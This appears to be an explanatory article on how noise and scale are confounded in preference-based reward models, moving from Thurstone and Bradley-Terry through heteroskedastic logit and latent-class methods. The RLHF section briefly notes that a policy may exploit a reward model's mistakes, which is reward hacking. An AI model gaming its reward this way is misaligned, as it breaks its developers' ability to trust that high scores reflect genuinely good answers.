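# Rater noise and reward scale in reward models trained on human preferences

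## What a choice between two answers can measure

A reward model is a neural network that gives an AI system's answer a numerical score that estimates how good people would find it. Developers train most reward models on comparisons. A rater, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The reward model learns from many thousands of these choices to assign scores that tend to be higher for the preferred answers. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

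Reward models rely on raters' inconsistency to estimate how much better one answer is than another. An answer that wins 90% of its comparisons with a rival gets a much higher score than the rival, and one that wins 55% gets a slightly higher score. But the percentage also depends on how carefully people judge, so a strong preference judged carelessly can produce the same data as a weak preference judged carefully. Reward models use mathematics from psychologists, statisticians and economists who met this problem decades before language models existed, when they studied choices between handwriting samples, pork roasts and ways of travelling to work.

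### One comparison

Suppose a rater compares answers A and B. Write r_A and r_B for the two rewards, meaning the value that each answer has to this rater. On any one occasion the rater perceives each reward with some random error e, and picks the answer that seems better at that moment. So A wins when

r_A + e_A > r_B + e_B.

The errors stand for everything besides the two rewards that affects the choice. *Choice theory*, a set of course slides from the Swiss university EPFL, includes among these influences attributes of the options and variation in taste that the analyst cannot see, as well as measurement error. For a rater of chatbot answers, they might also include skimming and fatigue. The noise scale, s, describes the typical size of these errors, and a larger s means less consistent choices.

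Getting from the inequality to a probability requires an assumption about the distribution of the errors. The usual one is the Gumbel or double exponential distribution, under which an error falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/s)). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof of what follows from it and credits the result to Holman and Marley. Define v_A = exp(r_A/s), and v_B likewise. A change of variables then turns the comparison into a race between two random waiting times, like two alarm clocks that ring at average rates v_A and v_B, and A wins if its clock rings first. The chance of that is A's share of the combined rate:

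P(A over B) = v_A / (v_A + v_B) = σ((r_A − r_B)/s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model, or the logit model for pairs. Answers with equal rewards split the choices evenly. A reward gap of one s gives the better answer 73% of the choices, a gap of two gives it 88%, and a gap of three gives it 95%.

Adding 5 to both rewards does not change the probabilities, because only the difference between the rewards enters the formula. Multiplying both rewards and s by 10 does not change them either, because the tens cancel. Both results hold for any error distribution, not just the Gumbel, because adding a constant to both sides of the inequality above, or multiplying both sides by a positive number, never changes which side is larger.

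In econometrics, a model is identified when no two values of its parameters would produce the same distribution of data (Canen and Ramsay, 2023, *Quantifying Theory in Politics*). Sample size doesn't affect identification, which concerns what one could learn from infinite data under the stated assumptions. In the logit, one of Canen and Ramsay's examples, errors with a scale other than 1 produce the same distribution of data as errors of scale 1 with the coefficients divided by the original scale. Choices between two answers therefore identify the ratio (r_A − r_B)/s, but not r_A − r_B or s separately. A reward model learns this ratio, and its scores are fitted rewards, r divided by s.

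### From 90% to 75%

If a rater's reward is 2.2 higher for A than for B and the noise scale is 1, the model predicts that the rater would pick A in σ(2.2), or about 90%, of fresh judgments.

Now double the noise. The rater values the two answers as before but works in a hurry, and s rises to 2. The fitted gap drops from 2.2 to 1.1, and A's share drops to 75%. Alternatively, leave the noise at 1 and halve the reward gap, so that the rater judges as carefully as ever but minds less about the difference. The fitted gap is again 1.1 and the share is again 75%. (The figures come out round because 90% means odds of nine to one, 75% means odds of three to one, and halving a fitted gap takes the square root of the odds.)

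A million more comparisons of A with B would measure the 75% rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but would not show whether the noise had doubled or the gap had halved. Adding more answers does not help either. If a third answer, C, lies 1.1 below B, then at the original noise and gaps A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 96%. Doubling the noise changes these rates to 75%, 63% and 84%, and so does halving all the gaps.

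### Fixing the unit

Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* presented a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone, a psychologist, assumed that a person's perception of each specimen varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around a typical value. He called the standard deviation of this distribution the specimen's discriminal dispersion, which could differ between specimens. He acknowledged that the scale's zero and unit had to come from outside the data, and he used one specimen as the zero and that specimen's dispersion as the unit.

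In Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, all dispersions are equal. If 90% of judgments favour one specimen over another, the two lie 1.8 dispersions apart. Edward Thorndike had earlier scaled handwriting in units of the standard deviation of the difference between two perceptions. The same 90% gives a distance of 1.3 in that unit, and the judgments fit both numbers equally well.

Thurstone also saw that distance and noise are confounded. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of three specimens, each with a dispersion 1.5 times that of the one before. In units of A's dispersion, specimen B lies 1 unit above A, and specimen C lies 1.5 units above B. Judges would still prefer B to A as often as they prefer C to B, 71% of the time, because the noise grows in proportion to the gap. No one can observe a dispersion directly and correct for it, because every judgment involves at least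 two of them, as he noted in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*.

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, working from the statistics of taste tests, gave each item a positive rating and set the chance that one item beats another to its share of the two ratings combined. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929. Multiplying all the ratings by the same number changes no probability, so Bradley and Terry required the ratings to add up to 1, as Bradley (1982) explained in *Paired Comparisons*. A rating in their model is the exponential of a fitted reward, so multiplying the ratings adds a constant to the rewards, and the sum-to-one rule fixes only where zero lies. The unit of noise is set later, when someone reads the logarithm of a rating as a reward and so takes s to be 1.

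R. Duncan Luce's Choice Axiom of 1959 restricts the observable choice probabilities. It implies that every option has a positive scale value and is chosen in proportion to that value. These values are unique up to multiplication by a constant. The axiom has no error term, so Luce had no noise scale to fix. Interpreting the values as the exponentials of rewards that people perceive with error raises the question of how to fix that scale.

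That interpretation became standard in economics through McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. McFadden derived the logit model from utilities plus random errors and gave the errors the standard Gumbel (double exponential) distribution, in which s equals 1. Logit coefficients have been expressed in units of noise ever since. Yellott credits McFadden with an independent proof that, under a mild condition, only Gumbel errors reproduce Luce's axiom for choice sets of every size. Yellott also showed that other error distributions give identical predictions when there are only two options. Comparisons between two answers therefore can't determine the shape of the error on each answer, in addition to leaving its size unknown.

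Setting s = 1 is therefore a convention, like measuring in metres, rather than an experimental finding. Reward modelling uses the same convention. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adopts the Bradley-Terry model as standard practice and writes it without an s. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explicitly lists standard logistic noise among its assumptions and notes that the noise constants can be "absorbed in the utility values". This is harmless as long as all raters share one noise scale. If their noise scales differ, each rater's rewards absorb a different constant, and the scores estimated from different raters' choices are no longer in the same unit.

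Recent surveys tend to focus on the other invariance, in which adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) states that pairwise data identify only reward differences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) states that the best-fitting reward function becomes unique once the reward of one reference answer is known. Both statements are correct when s is set to 1. If s is free, knowing the reference answer's reward fixes the zero of the reward scale but not its unit.

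### What raters can differ in

Two raters may differ in what they want, how much they care, and how consistently they judge. The table lists four imaginary raters who each compare A with B and C with D.

| Rater | Reward gap, A over B | Reward gap, C over D | Noise scale | Picks A | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 90% | 75% |
| Cares half as much | 1.1 | 0.55 | 1 | 75% | 63% |
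| Has twice the noise | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 75% | 63% |
| Has other tastes | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1 | 75% | 90% |

The rater who cares half as much and the rater with twice the noise make the same choices. Caring half as much means having reward gaps half as large, measured in a unit that means the same for every rater, and choices don't provide such a unit. Choices can distinguish the rater with other tastes. The baseline rater's fitted gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D, while this rater's is half, and changing the noise or overall preference strength does not change that ratio. Researchers call the variation taste heterogeneity when raters' reward gaps are not proportional to one another, and scale heterogeneity when their fitted gaps are proportional but differ in size. Scale heterogeneity includes differences in both preference strength and consistency.

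Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper gives a small example of raters with different tastes. Two judges tasted pork roasts from pigs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in one of the ten comparisons that included it, and the second judge chose it in seven. The diets look almost equal in the pooled data because the two judges' preferences cancel out. Under the large-sample approximation that Bradley uses, a test for disagreement between the judges gives a result that chance would produce less than 2% of the time.

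This separation of taste from the rest assumes that a rater has the same noise scale for every pair. Suppose C and D are long technical answers, and one rater knows the subject well while the other can't follow it. The two raters' fitted gaps would then not be proportional, even if their rewards were identical. Thurstone's three specimens are another example of this. A reversal is safer evidence of a difference in taste. If the errors on both answers have the same distribution, the better answer wins more than half the time at any noise level, so a rater who picks A in 80% of judgments and a rater who picks B in 80% must differ in what they prefer.

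In most preference datasets, the percentage pools judgments from many people who judged once each. In Sun and colleagues' model, each annotator has a fixed, deterministic opinion of every answer, and the randomness lies in which annotator gets the question. A 75% share can then mean that three quarters of the raters firmly prefer A and one quarter firmly prefer B, with no rater being careless. Thurstone took a similar step when he extended his law from one observer to a group. He thought the assumption was safe for practical purposes unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens.

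### Overall scale and relative scale

Choices never identify the overall scale. Given one extra assumption, they do identify how noisy one group of raters is in relation to another.

When a group of specialists and a group of crowd workers compare the same four answers, each group's choices yield three fitted reward gaps, because four answers have three independent gaps. If both groups share one reward function, the unknowns are three reward gaps and two noise scales. One of these five only sets the unit, so the six fitted gaps are more than enough to solve for the other four. If the specialists' fitted gaps are 2.2, 1.1 and 0.6, and the crowd workers' are 1.1, 0.55 and 0.3, the crowd workers have twice the noise. More choices would not show whether the two noise scales are 1 and 2 or 5 and 10.

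Without the assumption that both groups share a reward function, each group has its own three reward gaps and noise scale. That makes eight unknowns for six numbers, so the factor of two may not reflect a difference in noise. The crowd workers may be as careful as the specialists but care half as much about the differences between answers. The estimate of relative noise therefore depends on both the data and the assumption. A statistical test can give evidence against the assumption by checking whether the two groups' fitted gaps are proportional, as a shared reward function implies, but two groups that differ only in how much they care would also pass.

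Thurstone had counted unknowns and equations in the same way, but for specimens instead of raters. With n specimens there are n scale values and n dispersions. Setting the zero and the unit of the scale fixes one of each, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. The specimens form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair contributes one equation. With four specimens there are six unknowns and six equations, so the dispersions can be solved for relative to the first specimen's. Here, too, the solution requires assuming that the errors on the two specimens in a pair are uncorrelated.

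### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF begins with a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers. Raters then compare its answers, or those of several models. In an example Liu and colleagues give from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the rater prefers the second answer. For reward modelling, the record consists of the question, the two answers and which one the rater preferred.

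Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula with s = 1, by maximizing the average of log σ(score of winner − score of loser). A score has no meaning on its own because its zero is arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore objects that Bradley-Terry scores offer no trustworthy threshold above which an answer counts as good.

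The next step trains the language model, which in this role has the name "policy", to produce answers with high scores. If developers maximized the score alone, the policy could drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this step. The quantity to maximize is

average fitted reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

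where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β is the KL coefficient. The best possible policy has a known form, which Zeng and colleagues derive: it gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(fitted reward/β). Since the fitted reward is r/s, the exponent equals r/(β·s), and the product β·s, the effective KL coefficient, governs how far the true reward moves the policy.

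Some systems use a reward model without training the language model any further. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which answer the user sees.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. If a policy is optimal for some fitted reward, that reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the reference model's, plus a constant that depends only on the question. The constant cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. Developers can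 then replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the log-ratios and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

A reward-model ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in their random starting points or in the data they were trained on. Developers combine the models' scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty that grows with the spread between the scores. The penalty is based on the idea that a wide spread means the comparisons gave the models little information about that answer.

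## Comparing groups that differ in noise: the heteroskedastic logit since 1985

Choice studies usually describe each option by its features and estimate what each feature is worth. For chatbot answers, the reward might be b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × clarity + b₃ × length, with b₃ negative if raters dislike long answers. A logit fitted to choices estimates b/s, each coefficient divided by the noise scale s. If the fitted coefficients differ between two groups, the groups may therefore differ in b, in s, or in both.

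Williams (2022) gives three cases in a set of lecture slides for sociologists. If two groups have the same true coefficients but the second has twice the noise, its fitted coefficients are half as large as the first group's. If the second group has twice the noise and its true coefficients are also twice as large, both groups have the same fitted coefficients. If its true coefficients are twice as large and its noise is three times as large, its fitted coefficients are two thirds the size of the first group's, which makes the second group wrongly appear to care less.

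Linear regression doesn't have this problem. When the outcome is a salary, unequal noise makes the standard errors wrong but leaves the coefficients right on average, because salaries are measured in the same unit for everyone.

### The bias from ignoring unequal noise

Many analysts fit one model to everybody and assume a single noise scale. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, studied the effect of this assumption on the probit, a model like the logit but with normally distributed errors. If the noise varies, the estimates are inconsistent, meaning that they converge to the wrong values as the amount of data grows.

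If careful raters compare two responses whose rewards differ by 1.1, and raters with twice the noise compare two whose rewards differ by 2.2, a model with one noise scale will estimate the same gap for both pairs.

Kuha and Mills (2017) show algebraically, in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, that the estimated difference between groups can even have the wrong sign. For example, citing sources might raise an answer's true lead over its rival from 2 to 3, while checking the sources makes the comparison harder and doubles the noise. The fitted lead would then fall from 2 to 1.5, and citations would appear to make the answer worse.

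Yatchew and Griliches also showed that when a probit omits a feature unrelated to the others, their coefficients shrink towards zero, because the missing feature's influence becomes part of the noise. In linear regression, the same omission leaves them unbiased. If the missing influence is normally distributed and as large as the original noise, the probit coefficients shrink by 29%. Raters who pay close attention to something the model omits, such as politeness, will therefore look noisy however carefully they judge.

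A single noise scale can also make people look more alike than they are. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, estimated individuals' risk aversion from their choices between lotteries. They found that a standard model with one noise scale for everyone compressed the estimates into a narrow range.

### The Swait-Louviere test

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a procedure for deciding whether two groups differ in taste or only in scale. The table gives fitted coefficients for three imaginary groups of raters.

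| Group | Accuracy | Clarity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Crowd workers | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Students | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The analyst first fits a separate logit to each group, which gives the rows of the table, and then checks whether the coefficients are proportional. The crowd workers' coefficients are all half the specialists', so a plot of one set against the other gives a straight line through the origin. The students' coefficients are 0.5, 0.5 and 2 times the specialists', so no single multiplier produces all three.

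Because of sampling error, the two groups' estimates are never exactly proportional, so the next step is to fit both groups together. The joint model has one set of coefficients and a relative scale, λ, which multiplies all of them for the second group. The analyst can fit it with an ordinary logit program by trying many values of λ, multiplying the second group's features by each one, and keeping the value that makes the observed choices most probable.

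The first of two likelihood ratio tests compares the joint model with the separate models. With three features, the separate models have six free coefficients and the joint model has four free parameters (three coefficients and λ), so the separate models always fit at least as well. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If the groups' true coefficients are proportional, it exceeds 5.99 in only about 5% of large samples. A larger value is evidence of different tastes, and the procedure stops there because λ no longer describes the whole difference between the groups. Otherwise, the second test checks whether λ differs from 1 by comparing the joint model with one that gives both groups identical coefficients, using a threshold of 3.84.

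Suppose there are three pairs of answers, and the answers in each pair differ by one unit of a single feature. Each group judges each pair 100 times, and its choices match the predicted rates in the table. For the specialists and the crowd workers, the first statistic is 0 and the second is about 11, so the groups share tastes but differ in scale. For the specialists and the students, the first statistic is about 8, which is evidence of different tastes. With only 50 judgments of each pair, it would be about 4, and the students would pass the test. A group may therefore pass only because the sample was too small to reveal a difference.

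Different tastes can change which answer a group prefers. If answer A is one unit more accurate than B but two units longer, specialists choose A 73% of the time, crowd workers 62%, and students only 27%.

The estimate of λ = 0.5 for the crowd workers is equally consistent with their having twice as much noise as the other group or preferences half as strong. λ therefore measures relative noise only if the analyst assumes that the two groups have equally strong preferences.

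Ratios of coefficients within a group avoid this problem because the noise scale cancels. Specialists and crowd workers would both give up a quarter of a unit of accuracy to avoid one unit of length, while students would give up a whole unit of accuracy.

### Noise that depends on observed features

The heteroskedastic logit extends the idea from two groups to any observed feature of the rater or the task. It replaces the single noise scale with a formula:

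P(A over B) = σ((r_A − r_B)/s), where s = exp(γ'z).

z is a list of features, such as the difficulty of the question or the minutes spent on it, and γ'z is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. The exponential keeps s positive. If z is 1 for hurried raters and 0 for everyone else, γ = 0.69 means that hurried raters have twice the noise of the others. If z is minutes spent, γ = −0.1 means that each extra minute cuts the noise by about 10%. If z is a single indicator for group membership, the model is the same as Swait and Louviere's joint model, with λ = exp(−γ).

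The list z can't include a constant. *The Plateau Problem in the Heteroskedastic Probit Model* (2015) notes that the model is not identified when z consists only of a constant, because the constant would multiply everyone's noise by the same factor, which the reward coefficients would absorb. The formula therefore sets s = 1 for a rater or task whose features are all zero.

Comparing choices made at different values of z identifies the coefficients γ, assuming that the reward gaps do not depend on z. If hurried and unhurried raters judge the same pairs, and the hurried raters' fitted gaps are all half as large, the model attributes the whole difference to noise. It does so even if people who hurry also care less about the answers.

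This assumption is harder to defend when z describes the answers instead of the raters. *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models* (2026) defines an "effective index", which in the terms used here is the reward gap divided by the noise scale at each value of the features. A model with constant noise and that index as its reward gap gives exactly the same choice probabilities. Suppose each paragraph added to an answer raises the estimated index in its favor by less than the one before. Longer answers may be harder to judge, or later paragraphs may be worth less. If the analyst makes reward a linear function of length, a heteroskedastic logit will attribute the pattern to noise, but only because the linear form rules out the second explanation.

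### Are women's careers noisier, or do their articles count for less?

Sociologists took up the problem after *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999), which examined the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists to associate professor. In separate logits, each published article raised the odds of promotion in a given year by about 8% for men and 4% for women, which suggested that men got more credit for their work. But all the women's coefficients were smaller than the men's, and Allison suspected that unmeasured influences mattered more in women's careers, which would shrink every coefficient in the women's logit.

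Allison fitted a joint model with one relative noise scale, much as Swait and Louviere had done. Its log-likelihood was −836.28, against −832.73 for the separate models. Twice the difference is 7.10, below the threshold of 9.49 for this comparison, so the data were compatible with equal effects for both sexes. Requiring equal noise as well lowered the log-likelihood to −838.53, which gives a statistic of 4.50, above the threshold of 3.84. The estimated noise was about 35% greater for women. A further test, which let only the effect of articles differ between the sexes, found no significant difference.

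Allison acknowledged that the method can't distinguish a proportional difference in all true effects from a difference in noise. If every true effect were 40% smaller for women, a researcher using the tests would attribute the difference to noise, whatever the sample size.

In 2006, Robert Hauser and Megan Andrew proposed a model of this second possibility, in which all of one group's effects are a fixed fraction of another group's. Williams ran their program on the biochemist data and got exactly the same log-likelihood and coefficients as Allison. On Allison's interpretation, men and women got the same credit for an article, but women's careers were less predictable. On Hauser and Andrew's, articles and everything else counted 26% less for women, which would suggest substantial inequality. Nothing in the promotion records favours either interpretation.

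Allison had recommended using the new test routinely. Williams (2009) argued against this in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* and showed that Allison's model is a special case of a wider class in which noise can depend on several variables. Some of the apparent noise in the biochemists' careers may have come from an error in the model of promotion. When Williams added the square of the number of articles, which lets later articles count for less than earlier ones, the estimated difference in noise fell to about 15% and was no longer statistically significant.

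A noise formula with more variables can be misspecified in more ways. Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, simulated choices in which two variables affected the noise, and fitted several models to samples of 1,000. An ordinary probit, which ignored the unequal noise, gave reward coefficients about 50% too small, while a heteroskedastic probit that omitted one of the two noise variables gave coefficients about 65% too small. Replacing one noise variable with a stand-in made the coefficients 36% too small when the two had a correlation of 0.9, and 56% too small when the correlation was 0.7.

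For some purposes, these figures overstate the error. Both reward coefficients shrank by almost the same percentage in each of these simulations, so their ratio was about right. But Keele and Park had made the noise variables independent of the reward variables, which is a favourable case. In the cited sources' example, where the same feature affected both reward and noise, ignoring the noise reversed the sign.

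The standard errors were also unreliable. Even with the correct formula, the heteroskedastic probit's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time. Keele and Park re-examined a well-known 1995 study by Michael Alvarez and John Brehm, which had used the model to look for ambivalence about abortion. Originally, people with conflicting values gave significantly more variable answers to five of seven questions. When Keele and Park recalculated the standard errors by repeatedly resampling the data, the difference was significant for three.

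Kuha and Mills think most sociologists can ignore the problem, because they want to explain the observed outcome, not a hidden variable behind it. The chance of promotion, for example, means the same thing for men and women, so analysts can compare it directly. Kuha and Mills except models whose real target is the hidden variable, such as economists' models of utility. Whether a reward model belongs with these depends on its use. Predicting how often a group of raters will prefer one answer to another requires only the fitted gap between the answers, but adding up the rewards of different groups requires a common unit. Kuha and Mills argue that assuming some coefficients are equal across groups only moves the untestable assumption to another part of the model, and they recommend measuring the hidden variable better.

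### The choice of reference group

A joint model sets s = 1 for one group, and the published coefficients are that group's. The choice of group does not affect the fit, but it can affect what readers conclude. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) illustrate this with real and simulated data in *Discrete choice models*.

In one simulation, 5,000 people in group A cared about four features, with true coefficients of 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2 and a noise scale of 4.5. Another 5,000 in group B cared only about the last two features, with coefficients of 1 and −1 and a noise scale of 8. Although the groups differed in taste, the test did not reject the hypothesis that they shared the same tastes. Its statistic was 0.02, far below the rejection threshold of 7.81. The joint model estimated that group B was about three times as noisy as group A. The true ratio was 1.8, and most of the overestimate arose because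 group B cared half as much about the last two features. All four coefficients were statistically significant when group A was the reference, but only the last two were when group B was.

The same thing happened with a survey of 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile, who picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds. The model allowed noise to differ between the "most" and "least" choices, and between two unobserved classes of respondents. Two versions with different reference groups for noise had identical log-likelihoods. Three reasons differed significantly from the baseline reason when the reference was the more consistent quarter of respondents choosing the most important reason, but none did when it was the other three quarters choosing the least important reason.

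A coefficient's significance can differ between groups because a group's coefficients are the reference group's coefficients multiplied by an estimated scale factor. If the scale factor were known exactly, it would scale the coefficients and their standard errors in proportion, and every significance test would give the same result, but uncertainty in the scale factor adds error. Davis and colleagues simulated two datasets in which the noisier class had similar scale factors, but the estimate was less precise in the second. All four coefficients remained significant for the noisier class in the first dataset, and none did in the second.

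Davis and colleagues describe the noisier class in the second dataset as making choices indistinguishable from random ones. This means the class's choices were imprecise, not that its members had no preferences. The joint model assumes that both classes share preferences up to a scale factor, so it can't show that one class is indifferent to a feature the other cares about. That would require separate estimates for each class.

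Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the scale factor for every group, along with the coefficients rescaled to each group. They reviewed 15 papers that used models with unobserved noise classes, and none discussed how rescaling might change its conclusions. The omission may often be harmless, since the interpretation barely changed when they rescaled the results of three published studies with precisely estimated scale factors.

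### Scale in recent health research

Health economists use choices between descriptions of illness to value treatments, and some now test whether groups differ in scale, which reflects both the strength of preferences and the consistency of choices. *Patient preferences do matter* (2023) used a heteroskedastic logit to compare breast cancer patients in six European countries. Only Ireland's scale differed significantly from that of Poland, the reference country. The published tests compared each country only with Poland, so they don't show whether the other four countries shared a scale with one another.

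Researchers in health valuation, the branch of the field that assigns numbers to states of health, were late to model noise, taste and scale together. Karim, Craig and Groothuis-Oudshoorn (2022), in *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, wrote that no earlier valuation study had controlled for all three at once. They did so with 380 Dutch adults, who compared states described by the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire with five dimensions of health and five levels for each. Karim, Craig and colleagues (2023), in *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation*, applied a similar approach to Peruvian data and let the noise vary from task to task. Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk (2024), in *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, let scale vary between respondents.

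Detecting differences in scale between individuals requires several choices from each person. In simulations in *The Panel Information Matrix Test* (2026), a new test detected these differences in 98% of samples when 500 people made ten choices each.

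## Latent classes for taste and noise, 2007 to 2026

The methods in the previous section compare groups that the analyst can name in advance, such as specialists and crowd workers. Often, though, the analyst doesn't know which people are careless. A latent class model assumes that the population contains a few hidden classes, each with its own coefficients, and estimates those coefficients and the class sizes from the choices.

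Ordinary latent class models fix the noise scale at 1 for everyone, so they create extra classes for people who differ only in consistency. Suppose the specialists, crowd workers and students from the Swait-Louviere example are all in one file without group labels. A model with three classes would recover all three sets of coefficients. The crowd workers' coefficients are the specialists' divided by two, but the crowd workers would look like people with distinct tastes who care little about anything.

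Karim, Craig and Poteet (2021) write in *Does Controlling for Scale Heterogeneity Better Explain Respondents’ Preference Segmentation* that standard latent class models often produce unreasonable classes, with high variance and coefficients in an implausible order.

Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt proposed the scale-adjusted latent class model (SALC) as a remedy in 2007. It sorts people into taste classes and, separately, into noise classes, which the literature calls scale classes. Two taste classes and two noise classes are enough for the three groups above.

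### The likelihood

If a rater makes T choices, the probability of the whole series is

L = Σ_c Σ_k π_c ρ_k Π_t σ(g_ct / s_k).

Here g_ct is the reward gap between the answer the rater chose in comparison t and the one they rejected, using the rewards of taste class c. The noise scale of noise class k is s_k, and π_c and ρ_k are the shares of the population in taste class c and noise class k. The product over t is the probability that a rater in those two classes makes all T choices. The two sums average this probability over every combination of classes, because the analyst doesn't know the rater's classes. The log-likelihood of the dataset is the sum of log L over all raters.

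One noise class must have s = 1, and the choice of that class can mislead readers, just as the choice of reference group can.

A noise class adds fewer parameters than a taste class, because it needs only a noise scale and a share rather than a full set of coefficients and a share. Magidson (2018), in *An improved latent class (LC) paradigm to obtain meaningful segments*, compares models with and without noise classes on a survey about healthcare reform, in which people picked the most and least important principles from 15 lists. An ordinary model with four classes has 59 parameters and a log-likelihood of −10,392.8. A SALC model with three taste classes and three noise classes has only 48 parameters but a higher log-likelihood, −10,359.5.

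The better fit doesn't show that the noise classes differ in noise rather than in preference strength. Groothuis-Oudshoorn, Flynn and colleagues call the confounding of preferences with noise "perfect" in *Key Issues and Potential Solutions for Understanding Health Care Preference Heterogeneity*, their report on a symposium where health researchers, including Magidson, discussed these models. They conclude that no one can be certain a method has separated the two. Hess and Train (2017) add that the scale term in such models also picks up correlations between tastes.

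### How many choices it takes to recognise a careful rater

Suppose every pair of answers has a reward gap of 2, and that half the raters are careful (s = 1) and half are noisy (s = 4). Careful raters pick the better answer 88% of the time (σ(2/1)), and noisy raters pick it 62% of the time (σ(2/4)).

By Bayes' theorem, each choice multiplies the odds that a rater is careful by the ratio of these probabilities. A correct choice multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.62, or about 1.4. A wrong choice multiplies them by 0.12/0.38, or about 0.3, so one mistake outweighs three correct choices. The table shows the result after ten choices, starting from even odds.

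| Correct choices out of ten | Odds of "careful" multiplied by | Probability that the rater is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 97% |
| 9 | 7.2 | 88% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 7 | 0.36 | 26% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 7% |

An analyst who labels raters careful if they make at least eight correct choices would mislabel 11% of the careful raters and 21% of the noisy ones. With forty choices per rater and a cutoff of 31, the error rates fall to 2% and 3%. Real analysts make more errors because they also have to estimate the reward gaps and taste classes from the same choices.

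If each rater in this example made only one choice, the two noise classes could not be detected. The raters together would pick the better answer 75% of the time, as would a population of identical raters with s = 1.8. A preference dataset in which most people judge a single pair therefore gives the model very little information about noise classes, however many people it includes.

The model can estimate the size of a class more accurately than it can classify any one person. A few choices from each of thousands of people may be enough to show that about a quarter of them are noisy, but not to identify which ones.

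### Estimation and the number of classes

Karim and colleagues fitted their model of Peruvian health preferences by expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that starts from a guess at all the parameters and alternates between two steps. The first step computes each person's probability of belonging to each combination of classes, as in the table above. The second sets each class's share to the average of these probabilities and refits the coefficients and noise scales to the choices, weighting each person in every class by their probability of belonging to it. A rater with nine correct choices out of ten would count as 0.88 of a careful rater and 0.12 of a noisy one. The steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

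The algorithm may stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, where any small change worsens the fit but a quite different set of classes would fit better. For example, one solution might divide people by taste and another mainly by how consistent they are. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from many random starting points and keep the best fit. According to Magidson, local solutions become more common as the number of classes grows. The researchers at the symposium agreed that multiple starting points might not be enough.

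Information from outside the model can help predict which taste and noise classes people belong to. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, which produced a British scoring system for a wellbeing questionnaire, used separate measures of each person's answers for this purpose, citing the stability of the solutions.

Analysts have to set the number of classes before fitting the model. They usually fit several versions and choose the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus a penalty for each parameter. But in Magidson's survey, the BIC fell with every added taste class up to six, the most tested, with or without noise classes. Magidson chose three taste classes because the fit improved less after that, a fourth class looked redundant, and earlier research had found three groups, who valued equity, value for money and investment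 in future health. Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues also warn that the standard criteria tend to give more classes than theory and common sense would suggest.

### Museums, insurance and health

Burke, Burton and colleagues (2010), in *The Scale-Adjusted Latent Class Model*, surveyed 3,685 Australians who had recently visited a museum or planned to. Each person chose eight times between two imaginary museums that differed in 26 features, such as price, opening hours and tours. The BIC was lowest with three taste classes, containing 61%, 25% and 14% of people. Offers to encourage return visits appealed to the largest class but had little effect on the smallest, whose members were better educated and saw museums as a way to learn.

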